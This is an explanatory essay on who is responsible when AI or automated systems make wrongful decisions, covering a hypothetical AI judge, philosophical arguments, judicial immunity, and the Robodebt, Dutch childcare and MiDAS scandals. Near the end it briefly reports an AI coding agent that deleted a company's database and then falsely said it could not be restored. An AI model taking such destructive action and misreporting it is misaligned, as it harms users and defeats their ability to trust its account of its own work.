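|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Somebody who deserves blame | Nobody was careless |
| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own conduct to those it affects | The judge who signed can't say why the photograph didn't count |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a public decision to citizens | The ministry can describe its tests but not the verdict |
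| Active responsibility | People who know it is their job to prevent harm, and can do it | Nobody had the task of looking for evidence that the written reasons left out |

This division makes the problem easier to work on. Even if no one can be blamed when everyone took care, a court can assign someone to search for omitted evidence, and a ministry can refuse to buy a system whose verdicts it can't explain.

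### Is there really a gap?

Daniel Tigard denies that there is such a gap. He argues that people already hold one another responsible in flexible ways, by asking for reasons, demanding changes, withdrawing trust and sometimes punishing, and that they can do some of this to machines too. On his view, if somebody can explain what happened to Owen and correct the system, we have much of what we want from responsibility. Tigard is right about explanation and correction, but people who worry about a culpability gap are asking whether Owen can reasonably resent anybody, and his argument leaves that open.

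Johannes Himmelreich disputes the claim that nobody has control. He argues that a commander can control whether an autonomous weapon does harm without choosing its targets, because whether it fires at all depends on her order. Similarly, the ministry controlled whether Owen went to prison under an AI judge's verdict, because it could have left burglary trials to people. Other philosophers reach a similar conclusion by arguing that a machine has no freedom of its own to act. They say it acts on the authority of the person or body that put it to work, who therefore accepts responsibility in advance.

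Holding whoever chose to deploy the system responsible has the advantage of giving Owen someone to complain to. But the ministry had the same control over every verdict, good or bad, so it can justify the policy that led to some wrongful convictions but not his in particular. Ministries appoint human judges too, and people don't normally blame the minister when a judge ignores a photograph, because they can blame the judge. When an AI replaces the judge, her share of the responsibility has to move to the ministry or disappear.

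Peter Königs asks when these responsibility gaps are supposed to occur, and why they would matter if they did. The second question is harder for people who want to ban AI judges. Suppose that human judges wrongly imprison 40 people in every 10,000 cases and the machine wrongly imprisons 10. A country that rejects the machine so that somebody can be blamed for mistakes will imprison 30 more innocent people, which would be hard to justify to them. If the threat of blame keeps judges careful, a system without it could get worse over time, but regular testing might keep a machine accurate more reliably than fear of blame keeps a person careful.

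Gogoshin (2024), in *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, accepts that AI creates situations in which nobody is responsible, but thinks they are neither new nor worse than what came before, because the practice of blaming people was already badly flawed. Philosophers have long doubted whether anybody truly deserves blame, and there is evidence that blaming people can do harm. She thinks we should instead protect the development of responsible behaviour and people's willingness to take responsibility.

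She draws on Elinor Mason's idea that people can take responsibility for things they didn't fully control. Someone who discovers that an unconscious bias has made him treat a friend unfairly can own up to it and put things right, even if nobody could fairly have blamed him. A minister who visited Owen, told him exactly what had gone wrong and accepted the ministry's part in it would be doing something similar. But Mason had personal relationships in mind, where people own up because they value the friendship. A ministry has no friendship with Owen, so the law would probably have to require it to explain what went wrong and accept its part.

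### What is special about judging

Matthias also describes a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building and strands an executive on the 34th floor, so that he misses an important meeting. His company loses money, but few people would insist that somebody must be morally responsible for the lift's decision. Owen's imprisonment seems different, even if the chain of events is much the same.

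The Brazilian-German criminal lawyer Luís Greco gives the fullest account of the difference. In his book *Poder de julgar sem responsabilidade de julgador* (2020), he asks whether a robot judge is possible and whether it is permissible. The English version, *Judicial Power Without Judicial Responsibility*, reluctantly accepts that a robot judge is possible but strictly denies that it is permissible.

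Florio (2024) sets out Greco's argument against robot judges in *Predictive Justice in Criminal Matters*. Greco accepts that a machine may decide well and that existing constitutions don't clearly rule out a robot judge. But he objects that law joins power to responsibility, and a robot judge would separate them. To take responsibility credibly for sending someone to prison, a judge must share that person's condition, which means knowing that she herself is mortal and can be hurt, and that lost years can't be given back. A machine lacks this knowledge, so it would exercise power over the person without being answerable for it.

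Greco then looks for somebody else who could carry the responsibility, and rejects each candidate:

- **The programmers.** Large teams with changing members write such software, and perhaps none of them understands all of it. If one programmer really were responsible for every verdict, that person would be the judge of an entire country, with far too much power.
- **The company.** Greco doesn't think that a firm that owns the software can supply what the machine lacks.
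- **The defendant, if he consented.** A member of a mistreated minority may prefer the machine because he expects human judges to be prejudiced. Greco treats this as an emergency measure, a sad second-best that no state should turn into an institution, because the real task is to provide fair judges.
- **The machine.** Calling a machine guilty, in Greco's view, requires a very thin idea of what guilt is for people.

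He also answers two philosophical objections. He says his argument holds even if nobody has free will, because it depends on vulnerability rather than freedom. He also argues that good institutions can't replace a responsible person, because a state gets its authority from responsible individuals.

That last reply seems the weakest. If Greco only needs a mortal, vulnerable human being to answer for the verdict, a minister or the head of the court service could do so as well as a judge could. He has to explain why it must be the person who reached the verdict. Juries are a problem for him too. Jurors send people to prison, usually without giving reasons, and don't have to justify themselves to anybody afterwards. If they are responsible in Greco's sense, their responsibility consists mainly in knowing that the verdict was theirs.

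That may still have value. In interviews reported by Village Magazine, judges named moral responsibility as one of the things that separate judgment from logic, and one spoke of noticing when "logic is taking you in a direction that you shouldn't be going". A judge who expects to live with having jailed Owen has a reason to re-examine the evidence. Chesterman and colleagues suggest that, for some legal questions, the answer may matter less than how someone reached it and whom the public can hold to account for the consequences.

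#### Who is doing the condemning?

The argument for "meaningful public control" is based on what punishment expresses. A fine for a late tax return and a fee for a parking space may cost the same, but only the fine is a judgment that the person did wrong. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought that punishment expresses a community's condemnation and that this protects victims, because a state that ignored a serious crime would seem to accept it. The length of a sentence shows the public how serious the wrong was.

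Suppose a judge always imposes the sentence a program recommends, and never considers departing from it, though she is free to. If she gives one burglar three years and another five, the difference doesn't reflect her view of which crime was worse, because she hasn't formed one. She is responsible for choosing to rely on the program, but the individual sentences aren't really her decisions, so she doesn't condemn anyone by passing them on.

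On this argument, a judge doesn't have to decide every sentence, because the people who design a program can also express condemnation by deliberately making it treat some crimes more harshly than others. But they must be acting for the community. A private company has no more standing than a stranger to condemn Owen on everybody's behalf. The argument therefore requires agents who act for the public to keep meaningful control over sentencing. A company could still write the software, provided that public bodies controlled its aims closely enough. If the program learned its own way of setting sentences, the public agents would also need to understand how it did so.

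This requirement is more flexible than Greco's, and it fits some existing practice. When a legislature fixes a mandatory penalty, the judge cannot choose a different one, yet the penalty still expresses condemnation because the legislature chose it. A program that applied a published table of sentences could work the same way.

It is much less clear how the principle would cover verdicts of guilt. Legislators can decide in advance how wrong burglary is, but not whether Owen committed one. Nobody can condemn him without believing that he is guilty. If the AI judge had convicted him without any human review, perhaps no official would ever have believed it. In the actual case an official did, but only because she had read the AI judge's reasons.

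For the same reason, money alone wouldn't put things right. The court told the public that Owen was a burglar, and he needs it to take that back just as publicly. An automatic notice that the court has updated his record would not do this very well.

### Would a human signature help?

Requiring a human judge to approve each decision is the obvious way to make her responsible for it. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, lists what she would need: the ability to understand the proposed decision, enough knowledge of how the system works, the ability to weigh the moral and legal considerations, and enough time to do so. If nobody can tell why the system reached its result, she can explain why the court uses the system but can't justify the result. Owen's judge had the legal training but couldn't see how the system had treated the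 photograph.

The evidence is mixed on whether judges would use their power to disagree. In a 1999 experiment, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had people monitor a simulated flight. Those with a mostly reliable automated aid missed events that it failed to flag, and sometimes followed its wrong advice even though their other instruments contradicted it. Psychologists call this automation bias. But in three Dutch experiments that Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc published in 2023, the last with 1,345 civil servants, participants did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. The judges in Kentucky and Malaysia also did not always follow their software's suggestions.

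Deference to machines therefore varies, probably with how busy people are, how often the machine has been right, and how difficult or risky it is to disagree. The Kentucky and Malaysian tools were also fairly crude. A judge who has read hundreds of excellent draft judgments from a language model has much better grounds for trusting the next one, which makes the rare bad draft harder to catch.

When an AI judge is rarely wrong, a human reviewer can add more errors than she removes. Suppose the AI decides 10,000 cases and gets 50 wrong. A careful reviewer catches half of the errors, but she also overturns 1 per cent of the 9,950 correct decisions. She removes 25 errors and adds about 100, so the total rises from 50 to about 125. A reviewer who understood this might sensibly stop disagreeing with the AI, and her signature would then mean very little. The court could reduce the damage by letting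 her overturn convictions but not acquittals. Some guilty people would go free, but courts have traditionally preferred that to convicting innocent people like Owen.

Signing an AI's decision can also turn a human judge into what Madeleine Clare Elish called a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failures as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Porter and colleagues give the example of the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been negligent, but the engineering failures were also well documented. The driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and was the only one held criminally liable, while Uber's self-driving unit was not charged.

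Porter and colleagues judge whether a role is fair partly by asking whether the person can carry it out and whether it conflicts with her other duties. If Owen's judge had to approve forty decisions a day, she couldn't have read all the bus records, and the officials who set that number would deserve more of the blame than she would. A court that can't give her a realistic workload should say openly that the machine decides, so that people direct their questions to whoever put it there.

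### Can institutions keep responsibility from disappearing?

Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that AI need not make responsibility disappear. They use the term "ethics sink" for an arrangement in which responsibility does disappear, and argue that people create such arrangements through their choices about technology and organisation. Digital systems can keep very good records of who decided what, but only if somebody designs them to. An official who believes that AI is unavoidably opaque may fulfil that belief by buying an opaque system.

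Their framework has three requirements. An organisation should keep clear and fair lines of human accountability. The people whose work AI supports should be able to check that it works correctly. And the organisation should introduce AI only where doing so doesn't weaken its legitimacy or its ability to look after the state's long-term interests.

In Owen's court, this might mean that one named official answers for the choice of test cases, another for the level of certainty required to convict, and another for the rules on human review. The system would record which documents affected each verdict. When Owen asked what had happened to the photograph, somebody would have the duty and the means to find out. This would do much to close the gaps in explanation and prevention. There would still be no culprit if all the officials had done their jobs well, but any who hadn't would find it much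 harder to shift the blame to one another.

Schmitz and Bryson want the lines of accountability in a bureaucracy to lead up to elected representatives. This is a problem for courts, because judges are supposed to be independent of those representatives. If a minister had to answer in parliament for every unpopular verdict, she would have a strong reason to adjust the AI judge before the next election. One solution would be to put the system under a council of judges. The council would answer publicly for the system's design and mistakes, but ministers would have no power to instruct it. The public would then have less direct control over the AI judge than over a government department, as is already the case with human judges.

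#### Sharing it out

Buddeberg would spread responsibility more widely. She draws on the philosopher Karl-Otto Apel, who thought that everyone who can take part in public discussion shares responsibility for noticing and helping to solve common problems. She also uses the political theorist Iris Marion Young's work on unjust labour conditions. Young argued that people who contribute to or benefit from an unjust system share responsibility for changing it, even if none of them is guilty in the usual sense. Citizens who voted for cheaper courts and enjoyed lower taxes would share this kind of responsibility towards Owen.

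Neither Apel nor Young meant shared responsibility to replace individual responsibility, and it couldn't. If Owen asks who will explain his conviction, being told that society as a whole is responsible helps him no more than being told that nobody is. Shared responsibility is more useful for preventing future mistakes. Officials who handle a single wrongful conviction may see it as bad luck, while journalists, defence lawyers and researchers who compare a hundred of them may discover that the system regularly overlooks photographs.

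#### Holding the AI itself responsible

Porter and colleagues exclude AI systems from moral responsibility because such systems can't choose to act otherwise. Some philosophers say the same about people, which weakens the argument. Schmitz and Bryson rely on a different test, which is whether something responds to penalties. Officials can be held accountable because they care about things that others can take away, such as their freedom, income or next promotion. Something that doesn't respond to penalties can't be held accountable in the same way.

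According to Lechterman, the philosophers Luciano Floridi and Jeff Sanders think that an AI system can be accountable without being responsible, because people can penalise it by modifying or deleting it. Modifying the system that convicted Owen would be sensible, but people also repair faulty brakes without thinking that they are holding the brakes to account. If the system can report how it treated the photograph, it may be the best source of an explanation, but somebody would have to check its stated reasons because they might not be the real ones.

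If Howells-Whitaker and Lazar are right that a machine could in principle have a sense of justice, a future AI judge might come closer to deserving blame. Even then, blaming it needn't excuse anybody else. When a human judge takes bribes, people still ask who appointed her and who ignored the complaints. The present danger is that a developer or a ministry could blame the machine, announce that it has deleted the faulty version, and leave Owen's questions unanswered.

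## Who answers in law, and who has answered in practice?

If Owen sued the judge who signed his conviction, an American court would almost certainly dismiss the case without considering how carefully she had read the file. Judicial immunity protects judges from paying damages for their rulings, even mistaken or malicious ones. Without it, anyone who lost a case could sue the judge, and a nervous judge might favour the side that seemed more likely to sue.

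### A judge accused of letting AI decide

In August 2026, a federal court in Nevada held that judicial immunity would cover even a judge who had relied wholly on AI. T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer representing himself in his divorce, had sued Mari Parlade, the state judge hearing the case. According to Yona's *No Can Sue*, Parlade had denied five of his motions in a single document, calling them frivolous because they lacked a heading that the local rules require. Phillips said the heading was there but not in capital letters, and that the mistake proved a machine had read the motions instead of Parlade. This is weak evidence, since a hurried clerk could have made the same mistake.

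Phillips argued that a ruling made without any human thought is not a judicial act, so immunity can't protect it. The federal judge, Gloria Navarro, never decided whether Parlade had used AI, because she found that immunity applied either way. She used a four-part test: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether it happened in the judge's chambers, whether the dispute centred on a case before the judge, and whether it arose from dealing with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, the divorce was before Parlade, and nobody alleged that anything had happened outside her chambers. Judges also lose immunity if they clearly lack all jurisdiction, but Phillips cited no authority that delegating a decision to AI removes jurisdiction. Berman (2026), in *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies Even IF a Judge's Decision Was "Wholly" Made*, adds that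 no fact in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI.

Under the test, immunity depends on what kind of act the judge performed, regardless of how she reached the result. It has protected judges for much worse conduct. In *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), the US Supreme Court upheld the immunity of an Indiana judge who had approved a mother's request to sterilise her fifteen-year-old daughter, without a hearing or a lawyer for the girl.

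Phillips still had a point, because immunity exists so that judges can use their own judgment without fear, and a judge who used none has no judgment to protect. But a court could identify such judges only by questioning them about how they had reached their rulings, and every disappointed litigant could then demand the same questioning. Phillips's own record shows why courts are wary of this. The U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025) counted at least ten federal suits that he had brought over events in state courts, none of them successful.

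Volokh, who reported the decision in Reason, points out that a litigant can still raise the objection on appeal, through a petition asking a higher court to order the judge to act, or in disciplinary proceedings. These routes might correct the judge's ruling or end the judge's career, but they wouldn't normally compensate anyone. The decision comes from a trial court, so other courts needn't follow it, and it concerned a human judge. But American courts give similar protection to others who do a judge's work, such as arbitrators, and the maker of an AI judge might well ask for it.

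### Suing the state, its officials or its suppliers

Owen might do better against the state. The most relevant American ruling concerns MiDAS, a program with which Michigan wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. Grant Bauserman, who had received benefits for about six months, got a demand for $19,910. He protested on time, but the agency took his tax refund anyway and returned it only after accepting that he had been entitled to his benefits.

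In the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the seven justices held that people could seek damages from the state for a breach of their constitutional right to a fair procedure, unless the constitution leaves the right for another branch of government to enforce or another branch already provides an adequate remedy. Two of the three dissenters thought that only the legislature could create such a remedy, and the third would have refused damages in this case under an older test. According to the Institute for Justice's *Michigan*, the court also held that the state's general immunity from lawsuits is no defence to such claims.

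The case was about an agency, but a convicted defendant might also fail the test, because a court could call the right to appeal an adequate remedy. Other countries also protect court rulings from damages claims. In Germany, the state pays damages for a judge's wrong decision only if the judge committed a crime in making it, though a separate law compensates people for wrongful imprisonment.

Individual officials are harder to sue than the state. In the United States, they have qualified immunity, which protects them unless they violated a right that earlier cases had clearly established. When people accused by MiDAS sued the agency's managers, a federal appeals court let the case go ahead in 2019 because any reasonable official would have known that taking benefits in the way they alleged was unlawful. The evidence later showed that the four remaining plaintiffs had not lost benefits they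 were still receiving, and that the agency had sent them notices before taking any money. In 2023 the same court held in *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (FindLaw) that no earlier case clearly covered those facts, so the last two managers were immune. A new system is likely to create situations that no court has considered, so officials who automate early are more likely to be immune.

FAST Enterprises and CSG Government Solutions, two companies that had worked on MiDAS, argued that they were ordinary contractors and so couldn't be sued for breaching the constitution. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions for Reconsideration* rejected this argument. The companies' employees had worked beside the agency's staff, used state email addresses and reported to a state manager, so the court could treat the companies as part of the state for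 this purpose. But working so closely with the agency also allowed the companies to say that it had made all the important decisions. The claims against them were still pending in 2023, ten years after the program's launch.

### Secret formulas

Someone who sues over a program's decision also needs evidence, which may belong to a company. When Eric Loomis objected to the trade secrecy around his COMPAS score, Wisconsin's supreme court thought it was enough that he could check the answers behind the score and dispute any errors. Checking them would expose a false entry in his criminal record, but not a formula that gave a true entry far too much weight. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how COMPAS worked and received few answers. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2017.

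In the same year, a federal judge in Texas ruled on a case about teacher ratings in Houston. The school district had rated teachers with a private company's secret formula, and those with low scores risked losing their jobs. The judge let the company keep its formula secret but allowed the teachers to challenge the district for relying on scores that nobody could check. The district later agreed not to dismiss teachers on the basis of such scores. A similar rule would suit criminal courts. A company could keep its formula secret, but the court would then have to sentence people without it.

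### Defective products

Product liability makes a manufacturer pay for harm caused by a defective product, even if the manufacturer was not careless. American courts are still working out how far this applies to AI. One lawyer sued OpenAI and court officials after the officials referred the lawyer for discipline over a brief containing AI-generated errors. A judge in New York dismissed the suit in July 2026. The officials were immune, and Mealey's *OpenAI, Court Officials Escape Claims Over Attorney's AI-Disciplinary Referral* (2026) reports that the judge declined to take up the state-law product liability claims against OpenAI.

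In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and sometimes presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission has since withdrawn it. In *The accountability vacuum*, Medsker and Virmani (2026) see the withdrawal as part of a general retreat from regulation. The directive wouldn't have helped Owen much, because he would still have needed to show that somebody was at fault.

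Each country's own law remains, along with a revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The directive lets courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence, and presume a defect when the technology is too complex for the victim to prove one. But it covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of data. It therefore doesn't cover a false debt, or Owen's fourteen months in prison unless they made him ill.

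### Robodebt

The fullest records of who is held responsible when automated decisions go wrong come from government agencies. Robodebt, an Australian scheme that began in 2015, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. According to LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, a program compared the earnings people had reported to the benefits agency with the tax office's records, and raised debts where the figures differed. Benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records gave yearly totals, so the program divided them by 26.

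Suppose Mia earns 26,000 dollars from July to December, the first half of Australia's tax year. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the remaining thirteen fortnights, truthfully reporting that she earned nothing. In this simplified example, the full benefit is 550 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above 100.

| Per fortnight | July to December | January to June |
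|---|---|---|
| What Mia earned | $2,000 | $0 |
| What the program assumed she earned | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None claimed | $550 |
| Benefit the program thought she was due | None claimed | $100 |
| Apparent overpayment | None | $450 |

Over thirteen fortnights, the program calculates a debt of 5,850 dollars, although Mia owes nothing. Averaging is accurate for people who earn the same amount all year, but people who need unemployment benefits usually don't. Catherine Holmes, who led the Royal Commission into the scheme, called averaging without other evidence a "patently unreliable methodology" in the preface reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023).

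Mia then had to prove the program wrong. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) notes that the scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so people might have to find payslips more than five years old from employers that no longer existed. Others couldn't respond because of disability or distress. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* adds that the markers on vulnerable people's files, which were meant to protect them, often lapsed.

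*Accountability and justice* estimates that the government raised 1.73 billion Australian dollars in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people, and pursued about 381,000 of them for almost 752 million. Tribunals had repeatedly ruled against averaging. Terry Carney, a tribunal member, did so in 2017, but the government neither appealed nor changed the scheme. *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* reports that the government gave up debts based solely on averaging in November 2019, three years after heavy public criticism began. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced the debts to zero.

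The royal commission reported in 2023 that Robodebt was "neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. A court approved a second round of compensation only in June 2026. By then, the scheme had cost the government more than 2.4 billion dollars, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

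Taxpayers paid nearly all of this. In 2024 Australia's public service commissioner found that twelve officials had breached the code of conduct 97 times, but couldn't penalise those who had already left. The Royal Commission found that Scott Morrison, the social services minister who took the proposal to cabinet, had allowed cabinet to be misled. Morrison, who was prime minister when the scheme ended, rejected the finding.

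### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for childcare benefit. One of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. An official then investigated each high-scoring application without being told why the model had picked it.

The next step did the most to ruin families. Parents had to pay part of the childcare cost, and the authority read the law to mean that any shortfall or missing proof cancelled the whole year's benefit. A mother who had received €12,000 and couldn't document €200 of her own contribution might have to repay all €12,000. The authority also stopped payments to whole groups of parents because it suspected the agency that arranged their childcare. The model helped determine which parents faced the all-or-nothing rule, though it wasn't the source of that rule.

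Parents could go to court, but human judges failed to protect them. The country's highest administrative court upheld the harsh reading of the law until October 2019, and later acknowledged that it had done so for too long. In 2017, the national ombudsman had called for compensation for one group of parents. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee found that the authority, ministers, parliament and the courts had all contributed to an "unprecedented injustice".

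The state has since recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and promised each at least €30,000, but it was still working through claims years later. The government resigned in January 2021, but Mark Rutte stayed on as prime minister after the election two months later. Prosecutors declined to open a criminal investigation into the tax authority. The data protection regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for its use of nationality data, money that went from one part of the state to another.

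### MiDAS

Michigan launched MiDAS in October 2013, when its unemployment agency was deep in debt after the recession. The program compared claims with employers' records and sent a questionnaire to anyone whose figures didn't seem to match. FindLaw reports that certain multiple-choice answers led to a finding of fraud, as did failing to answer. The questionnaires went to online accounts, many of them dormant, according to the summary of the plaintiffs' case in Justia's *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* (2019). Most people learned of the accusation after the deadline to appeal had passed.

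MiDAS cases also involved income averaging, the same mistake as in Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency spread them evenly over the weeks. Someone who worked for six weeks and then lost their job therefore seemed to have earned money while claiming benefits. Averaging accounted for 72 per cent of one batch of findings that the agency reversed, according to its *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

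The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. It reversed 85 per cent of those that the computer had made alone, and 44 per cent of those in which an investigator had taken part. Human involvement seems to have helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed. Even so, investigators can't have been much of a safeguard if 44 per cent of the findings they took part in were wrong. The agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) says that in most of the reversed cases people had received money they weren't entitled to, but hadn't intended fraud. The mistaken fraud findings caused most of the harm, because they brought heavy penalties.

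The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's faulty automated system affected about 40,000 people. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) describes foreclosures, bankruptcies and failed credit checks that lasted for years. The agency stopped letting the computer decide fraud cases alone in August 2015. In 2017 it began refunding $20.8 million, and AP (2017) reported that the agency had dropped criminal charges against 186 people.

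A further $20 million settlement received final approval only in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). It covered about 3,000 people, an average of less than $7,000 each before any legal fees. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) explains that people could qualify only if the state had taken money from them without first hearing their side.

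The agency's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The state replaced the agency's director, and her successor promised to fix the problems, "not to place blame or take credit".

### From simple programs to advanced AI

These programs were primitive by today's standards. Robodebt did arithmetic, MiDAS followed a flowchart, and only the Dutch model learned from data. A current language model could read Mia's payslips and would probably notice that they stopped in December. We therefore can't infer much from these three cases about how often an advanced system would make mistakes. We also can't use them to estimate how many automated systems work well, because they are famous for having gone so badly.

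These cases are better evidence of how governments behave after a mistake. The error in dividing Mia's income by 26 is easy to understand, and finding it didn't require examining a neural network. Tribunals explained it to the Australian government, which carried on for more than two years. The agencies had money to gain, their victims had little money to challenge them, and each victim had to disprove an official figure. A better program would not change those conditions by itself.

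In one respect, better AI could make mistakes harder to put right. Averaging treated everyone the same way, so lawyers could prove a single error on behalf of hundreds of thousands of people, and the government could cancel all the debts together. A language model might overlook a photograph in Owen's file and a doctor's letter in somebody else's, and each victim would then have to prove a separate mistake. If the system were wrong in 1 per cent of cases instead of 85 per cent, officials would also find it much easier to assume that the person complaining was guilty.

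### Would legal reforms have helped?

Medsker and Virmani propose that every high-stakes system should have a designated person who is legally responsible for it, logs that affected people can see, and a specialised tribunal able to untangle technical causes. Naming someone achieves little on its own, since MiDAS's victims knew who the managers were and still lost against them. The choice of person would also matter because, as Medsker and Virmani warn, the employee who clicks "approve" can become a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame for the organisation.

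I would require the named official to suspend an automated procedure within thirty days of a tribunal ruling it unlawful, unless the government appeals. Under that rule, Robodebt could have ended in 2017. The tribunals that heard Robodebt cases understood the technical problem well enough, but each ruling settled only that one case.

Logs would have helped in some of these cases. A record of why the Dutch model had flagged a family might have led an official to question the use of nationality. In Michigan, a log could have shown that nobody had opened the questionnaire. But Australia's government already knew how Robodebt calculated debts, so another record would have changed nothing. An AI judge's log should record each step as it happens, because an explanation the system writes afterwards is less reliable. Medsker and Virmani, for example, describe an AI coding agent that deleted a company's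 database in 2025 and then wrongly told the user that it couldn't be restored.

Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove that anybody was careless. If Michigan had owed $1,000, on top of a refund, for every fraud finding it reversed, the roughly 44,000 reversals would have cost it about $44 million. That would have been a good reason to check the program before collecting penalties. The money should come from the agency's own budget, because if a general fund paid, the agency could keep making mistakes at other people's expense. There is a precedent in criminal law. The US government pays people wrongly convicted of federal crimes up to $50,000 for each year in prison. They have to prove their innocence, but not that a judge or prosecutor was at fault. The Dutch scheme shows that even a flat payment can be slow if officials must first investigate who deserves it.

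A right to a fresh human hearing would not be enough on its own. Michigan already had several levels of appeal, but only about 7 per cent of the fraud findings from that period were appealed, partly because people didn't know they had been accused. The hearing would have to come before the state takes any money, and the state would have to show that it had actually reached the person. It should also have to prove the debt. Even then, a hearing won't protect people if the judge applies an unfair law, as happened with the Dutch parents.

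The last proposal is to make the AI itself a legal person that can own money and be sued, as a company can. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested considering this status for the most sophisticated robots. Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, after the chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discounted fare for bereaved travellers. A Canadian tribunal rejected this argument in 2024 and ordered the airline to pay 812 Canadian dollars.

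An AI system with its own insurance could pay the people it harms, but the law can require insurance from whoever uses the system without making the system a legal person. If the system had no insurance, legal personhood would mainly protect the people behind it. If MiDAS had been a legal person, Grant Bauserman would have been suing a system that owned nothing, while the agency that ran it had more than $100 million in its penalty fund.
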